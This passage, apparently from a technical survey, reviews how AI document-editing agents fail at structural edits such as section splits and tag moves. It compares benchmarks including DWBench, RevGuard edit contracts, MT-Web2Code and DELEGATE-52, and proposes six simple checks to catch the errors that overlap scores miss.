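The test set, DWBench, has 1,708 instructions in 250 sessions, an average of 6.8 per session. One measure is for single instructions in reset runs, and the other is for whole sessions in chained runs. A language model compared the results with the correct documents. The table compares AutoDW, using DeepSeek-V3, with the best of three simpler systems and with versions of AutoDW that have less or more rollback.

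| System | Instructions completed | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best simpler system, which plans all steps in advance | 64.5% | 35.2% |
| AutoDW without rollback | 71.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDW, retrying only with new settings | 76.8% | 43.6% |
| AutoDW as designed | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| AutoDW with two rounds of rollback | 91.4% | 64.8% |

Planning one step at a time had almost no effect by itself, since AutoDW without rollback completed about as many whole sessions as the system that planned everything in advance. Similarly, making one replacement at a time brought no improvement in the experiment with small diffusion models. Nearly all of AutoDW's gain came from checking and retrying. Rollback raised its token use by 56%.

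The session results are higher than the product rule predicts. With 6.8 instructions per session, per-instruction success rates of 90.3% with rollback and 71.8% without would give session success rates of about 50% and 10%. Failures may be concentrated in a few difficult sessions, or the judge may be more lenient on whole sessions.

The benefit isn't specific to one model. AutoDW completed 54% of sessions with Qwen-Plus, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 67% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a current coding agent, which might already notice and repair many of the same errors. The check also can't detect a missing update, such as one to a cross-reference, if the model never planned it, because the check only compares each change with the planned step.

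### Limiting what an edit may change

A system can set limits on an edit in advance instead of judging it afterwards. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an *edit contract*, which records the document version the edit starts from, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must stay word for word the same. For an edit that changes the title, the contract might allow two changed lines and protect the author's name and the section labels. A language model drafts the contract from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces it. The software previews the edit, then saves either exactly what it previewed or nothing.

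The largest test used 30 small edits to LaTeX documents and three inexpensive models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test software was designed to interfere with the edits before the system saved them, for example by removing a passage that should have stayed. The results for Git, a version-control system that can combine separate changes to the same files, come from a later addition to the study.

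| Method | Task succeeded | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting whole files | 8 of 179 runs | 0 |
| Exact patches | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patches tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Exact patches failed in 134 runs and let a planted fault through in 132, so the planted faults explain nearly all the failures. These figures measure how well each method stops planted faults, not how often models introduce such faults themselves. Having a second model review the contracts made some of them more accurate but didn't raise the success rate.

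Git combined the changes without a conflict in all 176 runs that reached a merge, but it saved a fault in 123 of them. It succeeded in all 36 runs where the only complication was that the document had changed in the meantime, which is the problem it was designed for. It succeeded in only 17 of the other 144 runs. A clean merge shows that two sets of changes don't overlap, but it is not evidence that either set is correct.

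A contract protects the rest of the document but doesn't ensure that the model makes the requested change. In one run, the user wanted to replace the heading "What is Deep Learning?", and GPT-5 mini specified the first occurrence of that phrase, which was in a comment above the heading. The edit stayed within the contract, so the software saved it, leaving the heading unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested only small, local edits. A contract for a split followed by renumbering would have to allow changes in many parts of the document, which leaves more room for mistakes. It would also have to let section numbers change while protecting the sentences around them.

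### Checks that suit structural edits

Structural edits have an advantage over changes of wording, because ordinary software can predict much of the correct result. After each turn of the transcript example, a short program could make these checks:

- **Parsing:** The program reads the tags and reports an opening tag without a closing one, a repeated id or a contents list that doesn't match the sections.
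- **Counting:** Request 1 should raise the number of sections from four to five and leave one topic tag. Request 2 should change neither number.
- **Comparing versions:** Once the program has removed the tags and the contents list, the sentences should be the same before and after the split, except for the updated cross-reference.

Parsing is the simplest check to add, and Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend similar checks for code. Anthropic's documentation for its text editor tool includes a program that checks the syntax of a Python file after an edit. OpenAI advises developers to run tests or other automatic checks after a series of patches and send any failures back to the model. In Claude Code, an optional plugin reports certain errors after every edit.

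A document that parses correctly can still be wrong. In the main test of edit contracts, 8 of 144 runs failed to deliver the requested edit, but the document still compiled in all eight. In three of them, GPT-5 mini had garbled a citation command.

Counting and comparing need more information, because the correct result depends on the request. One more section is correct if the user asks for a split, but an error if the user asks for a new title. The program could take the expected numbers from the user or from a second model that is given only the request. The second model could also misinterpret the request, but the first model's finished document would not influence it.

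When a check fails, the system needs a correct version to return to. Anthropic removed the undo command from its text editor tool in April 2025 and advises developers to make backups. The sample code in its documentation keeps a single backup per file, so each backup overwrites the last. If a user notices two turns later that a split was dropped, the backup already contains the error. Keeping a separate copy after every turn would preserve a correct version, but the user would still have to repeat the later requests.

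Undoing only some of a set of edits can cause errors. In Visual Studio, a programming environment, Microsoft's Copilot marks each changed passage and lets the user accept or undo it separately. This works well for independent changes, but a user who accepts six of the seven changes in Request 1 and undoes the seventh will be left with inconsistent numbers. For renumbering, it is safer to accept or reject the whole set.

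Experiments have measured benefits from broader checks, such as AutoDW's rollback and the reviewing agent in Xu, Yang and Chen's refactoring study. There seem to be no published experiments measuring how much tag counts or version comparisons improve structural edits to prose.

### Evidence from real use

There is little evidence from deployed products. No published study of editing logs seems to count how often users receive a document with a dropped split or a duplicated tag. The tasks in *DocOps* draw on real requests, but the researchers constructed the files. DWBench uses instructions and solutions prepared for the test, and the faults in the study of edit contracts were deliberate. None of these can therefore provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

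Product documentation records a few faults and limits that could cause missed edits. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when it couldn't interpret a search pattern, even if the text was there. An agent looking for references to an old section number could have concluded that there were none. The tool now returns an explanatory error. Anthropic doesn't say in the documentation how often the old fault occurred or whether it led to faulty edits.

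A model can also miss necessary changes when a document is long. By default, Claude Code returns at most 25,000 tokens per file read, roughly the transcript of a two-hour meeting. If a file exceeds that limit, the model receives either the first part with a notice that the rest is missing, or an error message with instructions to read the file in portions. Older models must read a file before editing it, and a partial reading doesn't count. Newer models can edit some files they haven't read, so they could split a section near the beginning without having seen the references near the end.

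## Which tests catch a lost split or a duplicated tag

Structural errors barely affect the simplest score for an edit, which measures how much text the result shares with the correct document. Suppose the correct transcript has 2,000 tokens and the model's version differs only by an extra 8-token topic tag. A common formula divides twice the number of shared tokens by the combined length of the two documents, which gives 4,000/4,008, or 99.8%. If the model instead omits a 12-token section boundary, the score is 99.7%.

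A version with the right structure but 60 tokens of light rephrasing would score 97%, so both broken documents score higher than it on this measure. A stricter pass mark doesn't help, because one high enough to reject the duplicated tag would also reject a document with ten extra commas.

The test on 64 wiki passages by Tao and colleagues shows the same problem in real results. It included search-and-replace, the version that chose its own places to edit, and a version that filled in the correct places, which the researchers supplied. The table includes BLEU and ROUGE-L, a similar overlap measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

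| Method | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Required edits made | Other text preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace | 0.882 | 0.795 | 6.8% | 97.5% |
| Model chooses the places | 0.807 | 0.728 | 45.3% | 82.3% |
| Researchers supply the places | 0.808 | 0.755 | 89.3% | 95.0% |

Search-and-replace has the best score on both overlap measures, although it made by far the fewest required edits. SARI ranks the three methods correctly, at 0.411, 0.437 and 0.597, but it hardly separates the first two, even though the second made nearly seven times as many of the required edits as the first. A score for the edits alone separates all three clearly, at 0.061, 0.376 and 0.927.

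The preservation score for search-and-replace is also misleading, because its replacements applied in only 7 of the 64 passages (10.9%). If the other 57 came back untouched and the published figures are averages over passages, the model preserved only about 77% of the other text in the seven passages it changed. That would be worse than the method that scored 82.3%, though seven passages are too few to be sure. Preservation and coverage scores are therefore easier to interpret when both are calculated only on passages the model changed.

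### Separate scores for the edit and its surroundings

*MT-Web2Code* scores the edited area and the rest of a web page separately. In the track with small defects, a program compares images of the correct page, the damaged page the agent received and the agent's result. The pixels that differ between the first two mark the area that should change. The program measures how closely the agent's result matches the correct page inside that area and outside it, with an extra penalty for changed colours outside.

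In the track with missing regions, the judge, Kimi K2.6, rates the restored part on layout, elements, text, colour and spacing, and also gives it an overall rating. The six ratings are averaged. The judge then compares the rest of the page with the correct version block by block, with the restored part hidden.

The combined score in both tracks is

score = 0.8 × inside + 0.2 × outside

An agent that repairs the marked area perfectly but scores only 50 for the rest of the page therefore gets 90 out of 100. The weights can also change the models' ranking. In the region track, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 60.2 inside the marked area and 53.5 outside it, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 58.8 and 56.0. Flash-Lite is slightly ahead on the combined score, but with equal weights Doubao would lead by half a point. The paper publishes both the inside and outside scores, so readers can make this comparison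 themselves.

Even the outside score can hide a local error, because it covers a large area. One duplicated line in a long page affects few of its pixels. A tag that the page doesn't display, such as the topic tag in the transcript, affects none, so an image comparison would give a perfect score to a page that contains the tag twice.

Scores also depend on which model does the judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 scored the same reconstructions, and their scores correlated at 0.91, but Gemini gave full marks to about half of them and Kimi to about a fifth. Two judges may therefore rank reconstructions similarly but pass very different numbers of them at the same pass mark.

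### Reading properties from Word

In an image, a real Word list also looks the same as lines that begin with a typed bullet character. Park and colleagues therefore have a program open each edited file in Word and read the properties that Word assigns to its contents.

The program compares each property of the edited document with a value from the correct document, from the original or from the test's own records. For a list, the properties include the level of each item and the bullet or number that Word generates for it. Word generates nothing for a line whose bullet was typed as text, so that line fails the check.

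After a list edit, the preservation checks can likewise cover both the text of the paragraphs and the list settings of items that shouldn't change. Typed bullets could fail these checks too, since they add a character to the paragraph's text.

For some commands, the program also inspects the saved file. This check matters because in some picture edits by Claude Opus 5, Word reported the requested effect, but the file lacked an image layer that Word normally saves with that effect.

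To validate the method, the researchers collected 258 valid documents edited by agents and had three people judge each one in Word. The majority accepted 167 and rejected 91. The table shows how often five automatic methods disagreed with them:

| Method | Faulty documents accepted (of 91) | Correct documents rejected (of 167) |
|---|---|---|
| Word property checks | 5 | 28 |
| Word's document comparison | 2 | 100 |
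| Image similarity of at least 0.99 | 41 | 27 |
| Image similarity of at least 0.999 | 7 | 46 |
| Agent judge (GPT-6 Astra) | 11 | 20 |

At the lower threshold, image similarity accepted nearly half of the faulty documents. The higher threshold caught most of these but rejected more than a quarter of the correct documents. Word's comparison feature accepted the fewest faulty documents but rejected 60% of the correct ones, partly because it reported every edited SmartArt diagram as a deletion and an insertion, whether or not the edit was correct.

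The agent judge could open and analyse the documents but didn't see the correct version. It rejected fewer correct documents than the property checks did but accepted twice as many faulty ones. Accepting a faulty document is the worse error for a user who won't read the result again.

The property checks wrongly rejected 17% of the correct documents, perhaps because the judges accepted any valid way of carrying out an instruction. That rate can't apply to every system in the benchmark, because a system that made every edit correctly would then pass only 83% of cases, and Opus 5 passed 87.5% of the single edits.

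The property checks could also miss an outdated cross-reference. The published list of properties covers citations, hyperlinks, indexes and tables of contents but has no separate entry for cross-references. If "section 3" is ordinary typed text, a check that the surrounding text stayed the same could even penalise a model for correcting it.

### What a round trip can hide

In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues use round trips so that the original document is the correct answer. Round trips detect lost or altered content well, but they can miss a lost split or a duplicated tag.

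Suppose the first instruction is to split a hiring section out of the transcript's budget section, and the second is to merge the two back together. If the model never makes the split, the second session receives the original transcript and an instruction to merge a section that doesn't exist. If the model then changes nothing, the result matches the original exactly and scores 100%.

Reversing an edit can also hide a duplicated tag. A model asked to move the topic tag from section 3 to section 4 might leave a copy in section 3. If it is then asked to move the tag back, and it deletes the tag from section 4 without adding another to section 3, the document matches the original exactly.

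Laban and colleagues argue that errors rarely cancel out, because the second session would have to make exactly the opposite mistake. This is convincing for a wrong amount in a ledger but less so for an omission, because the second session has nothing to undo if the model never made the change.

The researchers used GPT 5.4 to check whether the model had attempted the whole instruction in each of 12,409 steps. It classified 16.7% of the steps as only partly executed. The researchers acknowledge that partial execution may inflate the scores, since a simpler edit is easier to reverse. The share of partly executed steps was 9.5% even in round trips that scored at least 98%, and about 20% in those that scored between 20% and 80%.

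The researchers sampled from every range of scores, so 16.7% isn't the rate for a typical run. The judge assessed only whether the model attempted each part, so a step it classed as fully executed could still contain mistakes.

A low round-trip score is also ambiguous because the damage could come from the edit, the reversal or both. A test could reduce this problem by saving the document between the two steps and checking its structure. After the split, for example, the transcript should have five sections and one topic tag. This check requires a few expected counts but no complete reference document.

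The result also depends on how the software compares the restored document with the original. Laban and colleagues tested each of their similarity functions by deleting blocks from a document. If they removed *K* of *N* blocks, the score could be no higher than 1 − *K*/*N*. Deleting one of a transcript's five equal blocks must therefore lower the score to 80% or less. This test helps guard against missing content, but it doesn't check whether the function responds to a duplicated block or a lost boundary.

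A language model judge would be easier to set up than 52 separate similarity functions, but its scores agreed poorly with the functions' scores. The researchers compared several general methods with the functions on 9,851 restored documents, and separately on about 4,600 hard cases in which the restored document was within 20% of the original's length. GPT 5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the functions' scores overall and 0.47 on the hard cases, where they accounted for about 22% of the variation in ranks. Two text-overlap measures reached about 0.40 on the hard cases, so GPT 5.4 was only slightly better.

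The judge tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, while text overlap scores often penalised harmless changes of form. However, these comparisons assume the domain-specific scores are correct. Unlike Park and colleagues, Laban and colleagues don't report how well their scores agree with human ratings, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in their own scoring functions.

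### Six checks on a faulty transcript

For structural edits, a few simple checks can detect errors that all these scores may miss. Here is a faulty version of the transcript after Requests 1 and 2:

```
Contents
1. Welcome
2. Budget
3. Hiring
4. Office move
5. Questions

<section id="1">
The chair opens the meeting.
</section>
<section id="2">
Spending is on plan for the year.
</section>
<section id="3">
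<topic>premises</topic>
Accounts has two vacancies.
</section>
<section id="4">
<topic>premises</topic>
The new lease starts in May.
</section>
<section id="4">
A member asks about the date given in section 3.
</section>
```

It has four errors: a duplicated topic tag, two sections with id 4, a reworded sentence about vacancies and an outdated cross-reference. A short program could look for them with six checks, which extend the parsing, counting and comparison described in the previous section:

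1. **Tags:** Every opening tag has a matching closing tag, and the tags are correctly nested.
2. **Ids:** No two sections have the same id.
3. **Counts:** There are five sections and one topic tag.
4. **References:** Every contents entry leads to an existing section, and every cross-reference leads to the same passage as before the edit.
5. **Text:** The sentences are the same as before, apart from section numbers.
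6. **Request:** The boundary or tag is where the user asked for it. After Request 2, the topic tag should be directly above the sentence about the lease and nowhere else.

The faulty transcript passes the first check and fails the other five. The table shows which check detects each error, along with three errors that this version doesn't contain:

| Error | Tags | Ids | Counts | References | Text | Request |
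|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra closing tag | Yes | | | | | |
| Two sections with id 4 | | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Outdated "section 3" | | | | Yes | | |
| Reworded sentence | | | | | Yes | |
| Duplicated topic tag | | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Dropped split, nothing else changed | | | Yes | | | Yes |
| New section starts below the topic tag | | | | | | Yes |

Only the counts and the request check detect the dropped split. The other four tests pass because the document is still the original transcript. If the new section starts one line too low, the topic tag stays in the budget section. The counts are then also correct, and only the request check detects the error.

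For the reference check, the program has to record that "section 3" originally referred to the sentence about the lease, and look for that sentence in the current section 3. But if another sentence had cited section 2, the program couldn't determine whether it should now cite the budget section or the hiring section, and would have to prompt the user to choose.

The text check should ignore section numbers, because a correct edit changes some of them, and leave them to the reference check. It should also count how many times each sentence appears, or it could miss a passage that the model wrote out twice. If the user asks to move a section, the check has to compare sentences regardless of order.

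The checks are worth testing before use. All six should pass on a correct transcript, and each should fail on a copy containing an error it is meant to catch. Park and colleagues ran the first test, on correct transcripts, for all 642 of their cases. The request check should also fail on the document as it was before the edit, because otherwise a model could pass it by changing nothing.

### Scoring every turn in chained and reset runs

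In the earlier dropped-split example, the model ignores Request 1, puts the topic tag above the wrong sentence in Request 2 and merges the last two sections in Request 3. A check of the final document would find three sections instead of four and a misplaced tag. It wouldn't show which turn went wrong, or whether the model could have carried out the later requests on a correct transcript.

The table compares this chained run with a reset run, assuming that the model handles Requests 2 and 3 correctly when it starts from a correct document:

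| Request | Correct number of sections | Sections in the chained run | Request check, chained run | Request check, reset run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: split | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4 | Fails | Fails |
| 2: move the tag | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | Fails | Passes |
| 3: merge | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 | Passes | Passes |

The section counts show that the split was lost at the first turn. The total is wrong from then on, but Requests 2 and 3 change it by the right amount. The check for Request 3 passes because the model guessed correctly which two sections the user meant.

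The reset run shows that the first failure caused the one at Request 2. Without the reset run, the model would seem to have trouble moving tags. But the reset run alone would make the model look better than it is, because two of the three requests succeed there, while a real user would be left with no hiring section and a misplaced tag.

If Request 3 had been to merge the hiring section back into the budget section, the dropped split would not show in the final document, but a check after every turn would still catch it. *MT-Web2Code* scores each turn in both kinds of run. DELEGATE-52 can score the document only after every second edit, because it has no correct version in between.

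Running the same checks before and after each turn helps separate old errors from new ones. Suppose the model duplicates the topic tag in Request 2 and then carries out the merge in Request 3 correctly. Counting the topic tags gives two both before and after the merge, which shows that Request 3 didn't cause the duplication.
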